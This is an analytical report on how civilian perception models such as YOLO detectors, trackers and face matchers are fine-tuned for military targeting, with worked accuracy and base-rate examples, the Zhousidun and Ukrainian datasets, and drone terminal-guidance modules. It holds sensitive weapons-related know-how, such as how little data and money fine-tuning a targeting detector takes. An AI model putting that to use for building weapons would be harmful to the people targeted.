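# How civilian perception models move into military targeting

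## What are perception models, and where do they sit in a targeting pipeline?

A perception model is a computer model trained to identify what is in images or video, where it is, or who it is. Civilians use such models to count cars at junctions, keep a drone's camera on a skier and sort family photographs by face. Militaries use the same kinds of model to find vehicles in drone footage, keep a target in view and identify people by their faces. Technology with both civilian and military uses is commonly called "dual use". The term fits perception models unusually well because their output (a box, a label, a name) is the same for both kinds of user.

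A model stores what it has learned in its weights, a long list of numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it by training it further on new examples.

Much of the policy debate about AI and weapons has focused on whether a general-purpose model might help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue that this focus has drawn attention away from the AI that militaries already use for intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance (ISTAR). Most military uses of perception models fall under ISTAR, and most of these models are far smaller and more ordinary than the general-purpose systems in that debate.

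### Detection, tracking and identification

An object detector draws a box around each object in an image, names its class ("car", "person", "truck") and attaches a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. The operator sets a threshold, and the software hides every box that scores below it. Traffic-counting software, for example, runs on roadside video. The Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI targeting platform, uses computer vision to put yellow boxes around possible targets in live satellite or drone video, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Civilian and military products can be similar. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukrainian volunteers trained models on footage from fixed cameras along main roads to recognise Russian military equipment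 as it drove past, according to another CSIS study, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*.

A tracker follows one chosen object from frame to frame. It does not need to identify the object, only to find the patch of each new frame that matches the object's patch in the previous one. It also has to keep following the right object when that object passes behind a tree or a similar one crosses its path. Skydio, a US drone maker, developed object tracking for consumer drones in 2014, used it to film athletes and later adapted it for military use. CSIS found that the company has shipped about 1,000 drones to Ukraine, and Ukrainian forces use them mainly for reconnaissance.

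An identification model matches a face, body or gait to a known individual. Typically it converts each face into a list of numbers and compares that list with the ones on file. If two lists are close enough, the software reports a match. A photo app does this when it groups pictures of the same person. The military version runs on surveillance cameras. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive explainer by a group that monitors civilian harm in war, describes systems that follow a person's face, gait or movement across several video streams. It warns that they can pick out the wrong person because of a resemblance or a similar daily route. An identification model also needs a file of known people to search, so whoever supplies the file has a large say in who can be matched.

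### Measuring a detector

To test a detector, engineers run it on images that people have already labelled by hand, and compare the model's boxes with the human ones. They first need a rule for when a box is in the right place. The standard rule uses intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = area where the two boxes overlap ÷ total area the two boxes cover

If two boxes of 10 by 10 pixels are level and one is shifted sideways from the other by half its width, they overlap on 50 pixels and together cover 150, so their intersection over union (IoU) is about 0.33.

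The tester picks a cut-off, often 0.5. *A Survey of Modern Deep Learning based Object Detection Models* (2021) classes a box above the cut-off as a true positive, a box below it as a false positive, and an object that the model missed altogether as a false negative. The tester then calculates two ratios from these counts.

Precision = correct boxes ÷ all boxes the model drew

A detector that draws 8 boxes, 6 of them correct, has a precision of 6/8, or 75%.

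Recall = correct boxes ÷ all objects really there

If the same image held 10 trucks, those 6 correct boxes give a recall of 6/10, or 60%.

Improving precision tends to reduce recall, and vice versa. A lower confidence threshold keeps more boxes, which catches more of the real trucks but also more tractors mistaken for trucks. Researchers therefore plot precision against recall across all thresholds and take the area under the curve, called average precision. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation of Object Detectors* (2021) gives the mean of average precision over all classes as the usual way to compare models. This single number is convenient, but it gives little information about which mistake a model makes at the threshold an operator has chosen. In targeting, the two mistakes harm different people, since a false positive can put a farmer's truck in front of a strike planner, while a false negative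 can leave a rocket launcher free to fire.

Precision also depends on how common military trucks are where the model is used. Suppose a detector catches 90% of military trucks and wrongly flags 1% of civilian ones. On a road with 500 of each, it raises 450 correct alerts and 5 false ones, a precision of about 99%. In a town with 10 military trucks and 5,000 civilian ones, the same detector raises 9 correct alerts and 50 false ones, and precision drops to about 15%. Precision measured in one setting is therefore weak evidence of precision in another, even if the images look similar.

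### The pipeline, step by step

A targeting pipeline is the chain of steps from sensor data, through a decision to strike or detain, to the action itself. The US Department of Defense's joint targeting doctrine (2018) divides this chain into find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The seven steps below follow the same order in plainer words, and separate detecting an object from identifying it.

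1. Collect. Drones, satellites, fixed cameras and phones supply the raw data. People decide where to point the sensors, and no perception model need be involved yet.
2. Detect. An object detector marks things that might matter. The doctrine's term for a detection worth evaluating is an "emerging target", which staff can still discard or place on the no-strike list.
3. Classify. The detector's label is a start, but often too coarse. Shelby Pierson ran analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which interprets satellite and aerial imagery for the US government. For general analysis "tank" is often enough, Pierson, in *Sensing the Threat*, points out, whereas targeting may require telling a T-72 from a T-90. If the target is a person, an identification model acts at this step. In Maven, human analysts review and validate the labels. Under the doctrine, staff should leave this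 stage with a positive identification and a location precise enough to hit.
4. Track. A tracker, an analyst or both keep the object in view. If they lose it, staff have to fix its position again and may have to find it again.
5. Decide. This is the step that doctrine gives to people. Staff check the target against the law of war, the rules of engagement and the lists of restricted sites, estimate the harm to civilians and choose a weapon; approval follows the commander's guidance. Software can help here too, for instance by ranking the aircraft within reach, but a ranking algorithm is not a perception model.
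6. Strike. The order goes to a crew or a drone pilot. On some drones a tracker now takes over the steering for the last few hundred metres, which engineers call terminal guidance.
7. Assess. Staff look at the result, usually on video, and estimate the damage. Defense One (2026) lists damage assessment among Maven's three core functions, alongside generating targets and matching munitions to them. After a confirmed miss, commanders may authorise a second attack, so a wrong reading at this point can restart the chain.

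Real operations compress this sequence. US doctrine allows for an aircraft that carries both sensor and weapon, which nearly merges finding and fixing and makes the approval process much shorter. Small attack drones shorten the sequence further. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, demonstrated its guidance module to CSIS. The pilot spots a truck on the screen and flips a switch, a red square closes around the truck, and onboard software flies the drone the rest of the way. The pilot decides to attack before the final approach. If jamming then cuts the radio link, the pilot cannot call off the attack, even if a bus pulls up beside the truck.

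How much the human decision amounts to is disputed. In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that people always make the final decision on whether to engage a target, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. Six months later, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported on a Washington hearing where critics raised the concern in its title. Both positions can be true, because an officer can approve every strike and still have no time to check the label it is based on. In the Airwars explainer, a fictional story built on technology that militaries already use, an analyst has three minutes to confirm that a man belongs to the enemy force. Figures on how long reviewers spend on each target and how often they reject one would be better evidence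 than either side's assurances.

The chain can also end in an arrest. Security targeting means identifying people for arrest or detention, and it relies much more on identification models than on detectors. The steps are the same, except that a checkpoint camera may collect the images and a patrol replaces the missile. NATO doctrine is broad enough to cover this, since *AJP-3.9* defines a target to include any person or group against whom forces can use lethal or non-lethal means. The United States has entered a reservation and keeps a narrower definition, under which a target is an entity or object that performs some function for the threat. A false match puts the wrong person in a cell, and that person may not know that software was involved.

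### Three ways a model reaches a military

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a range of access levels, from an app that people can only type into to weights that anyone can download. The three forms that matter most for military users are a hosted service, a finished product and downloaded weights. They differ in what the developer can still see and stop.

With a hosted service, the model runs on the provider's computers and the customer sends data to it. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the provider can monitor usage, limit it, investigate abuse, cut off a customer or withdraw the model altogether. But it may still fail to detect abuse. In May 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced that its reviews had found no evidence of the Israeli military breaking its terms of service. In August *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli unit was using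 Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to store Palestinian civilians' phone calls gathered by mass surveillance. Seven weeks later Smith (2025), the company's president, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft had disabled specific storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft's reviewers had examined only the company's own business records, not the customer's files. Smith said the newspaper's sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments. Microsoft could disable the services quickly, but it needed outsiders to tell it where to look. The same applies to hosted perception models, although this case concerned phone calls rather than images.

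A finished product is a drone, a camera or a program that the customer runs on its own machines, so the seller sees much less of how it is used. In the same May statement, Microsoft acknowledged that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers or devices, and said this is typical of such software. The seller knows who bought the product and can refuse the next order, withhold updates or end technical support. Any further knowledge or control depends on whether the product sends data back to its maker, and a military has good reasons to turn that off.

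Once someone has downloaded a model's weights, the developer can neither withdraw access nor monitor use, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Websites that distribute models can still remove a file, which limits new downloads, as *Beyond Release* (2025) notes, but existing copies keep working. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) identifies those websites and the companies that build on the model as the main remaining points of control. It also describes watermarks in the weights and tests that infer which model a copy descends from, but a determined user can defeat both. A licence that forbids military use changes what the user may lawfully do but doesn't help the developer see what the user is doing.

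These papers are mostly about large general-purpose models. Detectors are, if anything, a harder case. A large language model needs serious hardware, so there is often a data centre owner who could ask questions, whereas a detector can run on a module like The Fourth Law's, which costs around $50 to $100 including the camera and computer board. The forms also combine. A drone company can download open weights, fine-tune them (train them further on its own images) and sell the result as a finished product. The original developer is then two steps away from the soldier and may never learn that the product exists.

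### What counts as a documented case

Evidence for claims about military AI ranges from signed contracts to sales talk, so this report counts a case as documented when it has a named model or product, a named user, and a source linking the two, such as a contract, a teardown of captured equipment, a company's own statement or a journalistic investigation. Skydio's drones in Ukraine qualify because the company described their use to researchers for a CSIS study. The study also found that Ukrainian engineers rely on open-source vision models to save time and money. That finding is credible and important, but without a named model and user, it describes only a general practice. The Airwars story shows how the parts fit together but doesn't document a particular strike.

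When a company admits that a military uses its product, the admission is strong evidence because the company has little to gain from inventing it. A denial is weaker evidence because the company may not be able to see everything the military does with the product. Microsoft's first reviews were limited in this way, and the company reversed its position between May and September 2025.

The standard also biases any tally of documented cases, which will undercount the open-weight route more than the other two. Hosted services leave accounts and invoices, and finished products leave purchase orders. Downloaded weights may leave no trace until someone takes apart a captured drone and reads its memory, and Ukrainian developers encrypt their onboard software to prevent that.

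## How is a civilian vision model adapted for targeting, and what is lost on the way?

Engineers who build a detector from downloaded weights usually start with YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a family of fast, freely available object detectors. *Open-Source Assessments of AI Capabilities* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) describes the version maintained by Ultralytics as the dominant method in industry. Turning it into a military detector takes little money or skill, but checking whether it works in a new place is much harder. Judging by the published figures, it often performs far worse there than in its first tests.

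### What a stock YOLO detector does

Before YOLO, engineers typically ran an image-classification network over many patches of each image. In *You Only Look Once*, Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015) replaced this with a single network that predicts all the boxes and classes in one pass over the whole image. The original version divides the image into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell handles the objects whose centres fall inside it, and outputs two candidate boxes, a score for each box and a probability for each class. Every image therefore gets 98 candidate boxes, most of which score close to zero. The model ran at 45 frames per second and a smaller version at 155, fast enough for live video. It placed boxes less accurately than slower detectors, but was less likely to draw one around empty background.

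The model often draws several boxes around the same object, so most versions need a clean-up step, which *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) identifies as non-maximum suppression. The software keeps the box with the highest score and deletes every other box of the same class whose IoU with it exceeds a set threshold. It then repeats this with the highest-scoring box left. If three boxes on one truck score 0.91, 0.84 and 0.60, only the 0.91 box remains. The step can also delete a real object's only box. When trucks stand bumper to bumper and the camera looks along the column, the boxes for two trucks may overlap so much that the software drops one of them.

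The stock weights of current versions were trained on COCO (Common Objects in Context), a public collection of more than 100,000 everyday photographs in which people have marked objects from 80 classes. The classes include person, car, bus, truck, boat and aeroplane, but not tank, howitzer or missile launcher, so a stock detector may label a tank as a truck or miss it entirely. It can detect people without further training, but COCO's "person" class does not distinguish soldiers from medics or children.

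### Why adaptation is cheap

A network trained on COCO has already learned most of what a military detector needs. Its early layers respond to edges and textures, and its later ones to combinations of these, such as wheels and windows, which look much the same on a lorry and on a rocket launcher. Redmon and colleagues found early evidence that such features carry over to new kinds of image when a YOLO model trained on photographs performed better on artwork than rival detectors did.

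Fine-tuning keeps these features and attaches new labels to them. Engineers give the network a new list of classes, collect images with boxes drawn around the new objects, and continue training from the existing weights. According to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, a single algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images. Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that led to the Maven Smart System, began in 2017. It grew out of a cheap demonstration, for which one of its founders' colleagues paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone videos (Kraus, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, 2026). The model displayed a white dot whenever a particular object came on screen. This impressed the deputy secretary of defence, who approved the programme.

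The tools have become easier to use since then. Gupta and colleagues estimate that a newcomer can learn the skills from a day of online videos. That is probably optimistic for a model that has to work outdoors, but it is about right for getting a first model to run.

The model then has to fit on a computer that a drone can carry. Engineers can pick a version with fewer weights, store each weight less precisely or feed the network smaller images, but any of these can reduce accuracy. According to Gupta and colleagues, newer vision transformers beat YOLO by at least 17% in mean average precision on public benchmarks, but they are harder to train and poorly suited to small onboard computers. CSIS found that Ukrainian companies train small models on small datasets because such models run on cheap chips and engineers can retrain them quickly when the battlefield changes.

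### Zhousidun: 608 pictures of destroyers

The *Zhousidun* dataset helps show how far someone can get without access to military data. Researchers at the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab found it in August 2023 on Roboflow, a website where people share image datasets and train models. *Zhousidun*, or "Zeus's Shield", is the Chinese name for the US Navy's Aegis combat system. The dataset held 608 images, mostly of American *Arleigh Burke*-class destroyers, with some Japanese and South Korean warships and a handful from other navies.

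The *Zhousidun* labels are unusual because they mark parts of a ship, with boxes around the radar panels on each side of the superstructure and the missile launch cells towards the bow and stern. Gupta and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on ship detection and related work, and found that almost all current methods draw one box around the whole ship. A detector trained on labels like those in *Zhousidun* could help a small weapon aim at the radar itself. It could also help to tell a destroyer from other vessels by detecting a part that they lack.

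Outsiders don't know who made *Zhousidun* or why, and it has no known military user. The account name suggests a link to ShanghaiTech University. Gupta and colleagues think the account's owner probably published the data by accident, but they also say the maker could have been an academic, a navy scientist or an undergraduate hoping for a defence job. The pictures came from news and military websites and low-quality Google Earth screenshots, so the dataset is good evidence of what anyone can attempt with public material, though it remains weak evidence about the Chinese navy.

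Gupta and colleagues trained YOLOv8-large, one of the bigger Ultralytics models, on 557 of the images and tested it on the other 51. They then built a computer-generated scene of an *Arleigh Burke* in moderate seas and rendered the ship from points on a half-dome around it, roughly as a small drone or a satellite might photograph it. They counted a predicted box as correct if its IoU with the labeled box was 0.5 or more.

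| Test images | Mean average precision | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 images from the dataset itself | 0.926 | not given | not given |
| Synthetic ship, all angles | 0.45 | 0.87 | 0.26 |
| Synthetic ship, oblique angles | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.31 |
| Synthetic ship, near overhead | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.18 |

The model looks ready for use on pictures like the ones it trained on. On the synthetic ship, however, it missed about three in four components, and more than four in five when the ship was seen from nearly overhead. The boxes it did draw were usually right.

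The 0.926 score overstates the model's performance, because the 51 test images come from the same sources as the training images and the researchers reported the best score from the whole training run. The fall to 0.45 has more than one cause, since the second test changed the viewing angles and also used renderings instead of photographs. The high precision was measured in a scene with one destroyer on an otherwise empty sea. The researchers did not measure how often the model would box part of a ferry or a container ship, the error that would matter in a shipping lane.

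Gupta and colleagues conclude that militaries would be unlikely to field this model, but that it is a very good start. They expect a small set of real drone images would turn it into a powerful detector. This is plausible given how fine-tuning works, but they did not test it.

### Labelled battlefield footage is the scarce input

Gupta and colleagues, writing from outside government, argue that if everyone can download the same models, the difference between two militaries' detectors comes increasingly from the data used to train and test them. Pierson makes a similar point from inside government, calling data constraints and classification the most persistent barrier to wider use of computer vision in US intelligence. Analysts need pictures of the target, of unusual cases and of things that could be mistaken for the target. Much of the relevant imagery sits in separate classified compartments,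 and developers often cannot access it to retrain a model. Some of it has been erased. According to *Point, click, destroy*, when the Maven team tried to build a submarine-hunting algorithm, they found that the hard drives on the navy's patrol aircraft were wiped after every mission.

Ukraine has the opposite problem. The Japan Times (2024) reported that OCHI, a Ukrainian non-profit system that gathers video from more than 15,000 drone crews, had collected 2 million hours by December 2024. But a detector learns very little from raw video until people have drawn boxes around the objects in it. The largest labelled Ukrainian set with a published size has 5 million frames, which would make about 46 hours of video if they were consecutive and ran at 30 frames per second. Labellers don't work through consecutive frames, because neighbouring ones are nearly identical, so this comparison understates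 the variety in the labelled set, but it still gives an idea of how little of the footage anyone has labelled.

That set belongs to the Avengers, a team in Ukraine's Ministry of Defence that grew out of the volunteers who had trained models on roadside camera footage in 2022. Those first models became much less useful within months, because Russian forces retreated from northern Ukraine and their vehicles stopped driving freely along the roads. The team had to start again with drone video, in which viewing angles, resolution and object sizes all varied.

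The team first wrote rules for labelling, covering matters such as resolution and season, so that volunteers and companies could share the work and still produce consistent labels. It calls the result a "universal military data set", which developers can filter into smaller sets for particular jobs. CEPA, a Washington think tank, gives the example of a company that wants to intercept Shaheds, the long-range attack drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. That company needs thousands of pictures of Shaheds but none of trenches.

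The Avengers team also built a separate validation set that shares no content with the training data. For a given Russian tank, it includes examples in other paint colours, under camouflage, in bushes or behind an anti-drone net. This is a much harder test than the 51 *Zhousidun* images, so a high score on it would be stronger evidence that the model can recognise targets.

With experience, the team moved towards many small models, each for one kind of footage, such as video from a particular type of drone. CSIS reports that these were much more accurate than a single model for everything, which fits the other evidence that detectors lose accuracy in conditions they weren't trained on. But someone has to choose the right model for the conditions, and retrain it when they change.

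Outside developers can use the data without seeing all of it. An official told UNITED24 Media for *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI* that developers submit their training code to the ministry's platform, where the training happens, and cannot copy the footage. *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab* (Ritters, 2026) describes the portal that opened in March 2026 as giving allied governments and companies "direct access" to more than two million hours of video. The ministry's description is more specific and probably the better guide to what developers can do. The restriction protects the footage more than it limits where the resulting capability ends up, because a model has to leave the platform to fly on a drone, and its weights carry what it learned from the data.

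The platform, now called Avengers Labs, opened to Ukrainian companies in August 2026, according to OECD's *Ukraine Grants Defense Firms Access to AI Platform for Autonomous Military Drones* (2026). Applicants must have no business in Russia, no owners or managers with ties to it, and no sanctions against them, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. The same month, Britain signed an agreement that will give it access. A defence source said Britain was considering the data for "decision support and target identification functions", according to Rozouvan's *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* (2026). A second Ukrainian platform, Brave1 Dataroom, runs on software from the US company Palantir and launched with visual and thermal images of aerial targets, mainly Shahed drones, according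 to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine launches platform for testing AI models based on frontline data* (2026). By June, more than 100 Ukrainian companies had access to it, UNITED24 Media reported.

Labelled war footage is also becoming a commercial product. In June 2026 Enabled Intelligence, a data-labelling company in Virginia, began offering a collection drawn from more than half a million hours of Ukrainian drone footage, according to DefenseScoop's *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’* (2026). Its labels cover vehicles, objects in the air and activity on the ground. The collection is meant for approved buyers in Ukraine, the United States and other NATO countries to train their own models. The chief executive did not disclose the source of the footage or the company's defence customers. He suggested that delivery drones could use the same data, so images of combat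 may end up in civilian models too.

### What changes between the training set and the battlefield

A detector learns whatever separates the labelled objects from everything else in its training images, including the background. *Point, click, destroy* reports that Maven's models had success rates of 70% in Afghanistan and 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of yellow dust. The review does not define "success", but the rate fell by more than half even though the people had changed much less than the scenery behind them.

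The change in viewpoint causes a similar loss. Most COCO photographs are taken from about eye level, where a truck's wheels, windscreen and side are visible, but from directly above the truck looks like a rectangle. Fine-tuning on aerial images recovers much of the loss, but only for the heights and angles in those images, so Avengers lets a drone maker ask for footage that matches its own camera and flight altitude.

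A target's size in pixels depends partly on how much the software shrinks the image. Suppose a drone's image is 1,920 pixels wide and covers 400 metres of ground. A tank hull 7 metres long takes up about 34 pixels. If the software shrinks the image to 640 pixels across, the width that Gupta and colleagues used, the hull takes up about 11. A person at the same distance is two or three pixels wide at most, which is hardly enough to show a head, let alone a rifle. Cutting the image into tiles and checking each one keeps the detail but requires many more passes through the network. CSIS reports that the range at which Ukrainian onboard systems recognise targets has increased from 300 metres to about 1 kilometre in combat, and up to 2 kilometres in ideal conditions.

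Fog, rain, snow and darkness remove detail or change how everything looks. Thermal cameras help at night, but their images look different, so the model needs thermal examples as well. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson described small uncrewed boats whose software could lose track of a ship when spray got on the lens.

War also changes what targets look like. Maven's algorithms had difficulty identifying Russian tanks that had lost their turrets, because they no longer looked like intact tanks. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that in the first weeks of the 2022 invasion the software was not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks, so American teams gathered new satellite images and had the algorithms retrained overnight. The speed of the retraining supports the case for fine-tuning, but it depended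 on fresh images of long columns of tanks, which were unusually easy to find.

The enemy also tries to make the detector fail. Both armies in Ukraine put out inflatable tanks and fake artillery, and Miller (2026), in *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones*, reported in November that Russia was placing mannequins in trenches. The CSIS study says in one place that AI counters decoys that would fool the eye, and in another that decoys confuse both algorithms and human operators. Probably both happen, depending on whether the training data already includes that kind of decoy. A new decoy works until somebody has collected and labelled enough pictures of it, so Ukrainian engineers retrain their models frequently.

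### How accurate are the detectors in use?

The best-known comparison between Maven and human analysts is now old. Manson reported for Bloomberg in 2024 that analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so closer to 60% of the time, and 30% in snow.

Earlier reports of Maven's accuracy seem to contradict each other. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, citing Defense One, says that a week into Maven's first combat trials its algorithm could identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy. Kraus notes that, according to Manson's book, the early detections were wrong more than half the time and special operators in Somalia disconnected the software. These reports could both be true, because "accuracy" with no definition could mean the share of objects found or the share of detections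 that are correct. If 100 objects are present and a detector finds 80 of them but also draws 100 boxes around nothing of interest, it has found 80% of the objects, but 56% of its boxes are wrong. Neither measure captures flicker. The software judged each video frame separately, so boxes flickered on and off, which Manson told Hendrix analysts found very distracting. Requiring an object to appear in several frames in a row would remove much of the flicker, but it would not help with a tractor that resembles a launcher in every frame.

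The newest official figure comes from Ukraine's defence ministry, which says that a system trained on the Avengers dataset processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and detects 70% of all enemy targets in real time. The 70% is a claimed recall rate, and the ministry is recruiting users for its platform. It gives no false-alarm rate and does not explain how anyone counted the targets that both the software and the human viewers missed. The headline of UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?* gives a detection time of 2.2 seconds for Russian hardware.

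*Point, click, destroy* gives a rare figure for false alarms. Long after Maven arrived in Ukraine, the system was still making ten incorrect detections per square kilometre it assessed. At that rate, a strip of front 30 kilometres long and 10 kilometres deep would produce 3,000 false alarms.

Detectors that run on the drone itself seem to have a worse record, at least in the United States. Manson told Bateman that automatic target recognition had not been successful on the drones in the Pentagon's programme, although the adapted Maven algorithms could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer in a demonstration. She attributed the failure partly to late deliveries and the difficulty of fitting one set of algorithms to many manufacturers' drones, so it is not a reliable test of the models themselves.

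Nearly all of these Maven figures come from one reporter's work, through her articles, reviews of her book or interviews about it. She had unusual access and no obvious reason to flatter the programme, but because the figures share a source, they are not independent evidence for one another.

Pierson disagrees. She considers the technology mature, blames institutions for the delay, and complains that analysts treat automation as merely advisory even when models outperform people. She has a good case for using models to scan wide areas for change, since no workforce can look at everything and an analyst can discard a bad alert. Software can also detect things faster. Just before one planned drone strike, an analyst took 40 seconds to spot a shepherd walking into view, and Maven, tested later on the same video, took less than one. But no public figures show software identifying targets more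 accurately than trained analysts, and Pierson herself sets a higher bar for targeting, writing that analysts must validate a model's output across sensors, conditions and time. MeriTalk reports that her former agency has begun to accredit models against formal criteria for accuracy and reliability, and that two have passed, one of them from Maven. False-alarm rates from that process, broken down by terrain and season, would settle much of this argument.

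### Ten thousand vehicles

Because precision falls when military vehicles are rare, even a detector with good scores can produce a list made up mostly of civilians. Suppose that 10,000 vehicles use the roads of a region and 100 of them are military. A detector with 90% recall finds 90 of the 100. If it also raises a false alarm on 5% of the 9,900 civilian vehicles, it flags 495 of those. In general:

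Precision = (recall × military share) ÷ (recall × military share + false-alarm rate × civilian share)

In this example, about 15% of the 585 vehicles on the list are military, from 0.009 ÷ (0.009 + 0.0495), and the rest, roughly five in every six, are civilian.

If snow cuts recall to 30%, the level reported for Maven, and the false-alarm rate stays the same, the list holds 30 military vehicles and 495 civilian ones, and precision falls to about 6%. Even a detector that found all 100 military vehicles would have a precision of only 17% at that false-alarm rate. To reach 90% precision while finding 90 of them, it could raise only 10 false alarms among 9,900 civilian vehicles, a rate of 0.1%, or one-fiftieth of the original. A higher confidence threshold would move the false-alarm rate toward that level but lower recall.

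The results are very different where civilians are scarce. In a closed patch of sea with 80 warships and 20 civilian boats, the same detector would flag 72 warships and one civilian boat. Manson heard a similar argument about a war in the western Pacific, that planners would tolerate more error there than in a city because commercial ships would have had time to leave. The argument holds only if those ships have left.

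On land, human reviewers usually check the alerts. A reviewer who spends one minute on each of the 585 alerts needs almost ten hours. If that reviewer keeps every true detection and wrongly accepts one false alarm in ten, about 50 civilian vehicles remain on the list with the 90 military ones. Ukraine's defence ministry also describes an unmanned system entering an area, detecting a target autonomously and acting "in accordance with the mission logic". Without an operator to confirm each target, such a system would rely solely on the detector's precision. The ministry's inspector general, Yurii Myronenko, told UNITED24 Media that the operator still decides whether to engage.

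## How did open-source detectors and consumer tracking software reach attack drones?

Most small attack drones miss their targets. The usual kind in Ukraine is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot steers by watching live video from its nose camera. Ukrainian operators told CSIS that missions with cheap FPV drones usually have a success rate of only about 10 to 15%, and that even highly skilled pilots typically manage 30 to 50%. Both armies therefore wanted software that could steer the drone over the last few hundred metres, and Ukrainian engineers found much of what they needed in free downloads and consumer technology.

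### Why pilots lose their targets

Jamming accounts for many failed drone attacks. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that block radio signals within about 200 to 300 metres, so a pilot may fly a drone for several kilometres and lose the picture just before impact. Hills and buildings can also cut the signal. Even a working link can lag by two or three seconds, during which a truck at 60 km/h travels 33 to 50 metres.

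Terminal guidance avoids most of this, because the pilot can lock on to the target from outside the jammed area. CSIS estimates that such software raises the success rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, so that a unit needs one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These estimates are consistent, since the average number of drones per hit is 1 divided by the hit rate, or about eight at 12% and 1.3 at 75%. But the evidence comes from interviews with officials, soldiers and manufacturers rather than a published count of flights, and manufacturers have an interest in reporting a high success rate.

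### Petcube, Odd Systems and The Fourth Law

Yaroslav Azhnyuk co-founded Petcube, which makes home cameras that let people watch and play with their pets by phone. He says in NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) that the company has sold a million of them. Azhnyuk stepped down as chief executive on the day of Russia's full-scale invasion, and by 2023 he had launched two defence companies. Odd Systems makes drones and components, and The Fourth Law makes the guidance module that CSIS saw demonstrated. Their engineers used YOLO to give FPV drones image recognition, according to the trade site DroneXL's summary of an April 2026 New York Times profile.

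DroneXL describes the weapons as a reuse of Petcube's "core technology stack", which probably overstates the link. YOLO came from academic researchers, and DroneXL does not identify any Petcube code or model in the drones. Azhnyuk more likely brought experience with cheap cameras, remote control and image recognition. The head of the test team told NPR that the network was trained on hours of combat footage to recognise vehicles, light armoured vehicles, tanks and flying objects. DroneXL also does not specify the version of YOLO, which matters because different groups maintain different versions under different licences.

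The module adds about $70 to the price of a drone. It takes over for the last 500 metres according to the company's specifications, or roughly 400 yards (370 metres) according to the Times. Many rival systems track a group of pixels, a little like a camera's autofocus, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian startup says its drones could work on their own*. This method is fragile because the target grows in the picture as the drone approaches. Between 500 metres and 50 metres, a truck becomes ten times longer and taller, so a patch that covered the whole truck may now cover only a wheel, and the tracker can slide off onto the road. The Fourth Law's software keeps finding the vehicle's outline and aims for the middle of it. That requires a network that recognises vehicles, presumably YOLO.

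NPR watched a similar test to the CSIS demonstration in a field outside Kyiv. An employee drove an old car along a dirt track, and once the pilot had locked on to it, the unarmed drone flew itself to the car. The test confirms that the software can follow a moving car in open country, but it doesn't show how often drones using it would hit their targets in combat.

Azhnyuk told the Kyiv Independent that thousands of the modules were at the front by mid-2025, including some with the 58th Separate Motorized Infantry Brigade. DroneXL reported that more than 50 Ukrainian units were using the companies' systems by April 2026. The product and a user are both named, and the manufacturer itself has stated the connection between them. Along with the Times's report on YOLO, this is the clearest documented route from a freely available detector to an attack drone.

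The evidence that the module works as well as reported is much weaker. DroneXL reports that the hit rate rose from 20% to 80%, which it describes as preliminary brigade-level data. It doesn't give the number of flights, the types of target or the skill of the crews. If a brigade gave the modules to its best pilots, their hit rate would have been higher anyway.

It is also unclear what counted as an attempt. If the brigades counted only drones whose pilots had locked on, the figure leaves out every drone lost earlier. Suppose 100 drones take off, 40 crash or lose their link before the pilot can lock on, and 80% of the other 60 hit. Then 48 of the 100 succeed, far more than 20 but well short of 80. Such losses are a real problem. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Institute for the Study of War, 2025) cites a Ukrainian manufacturer's complaint that forces struggle to get quadcopters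 with machine vision within range of a target.

The module would be worth buying, though, even if it performed much worse than reported. Suppose an ordinary drone costs $500 and hits 20% of the time, so each hit costs $2,500. Adding a $70 module raises the drone's cost to $570, and a hit rate of about 23% is enough to keep the cost per hit the same. At 80%, each hit would cost about $710. An army facing these prices would be sensible to buy the module on preliminary evidence rather than wait for a careful trial.

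### Removing the pilot

Odd Systems is also testing versions that need no pilot after takeoff. According to DroneXL, they fly a planned route and strike targets identified from a pre-loaded database, so people only plan the mission. In mid-2025, Azhnyuk expected isolated demonstrations of full autonomy by the end of that year. The company's head of testing told NPR in October 2026 that the drones in regular use still depend on a person to select the target.

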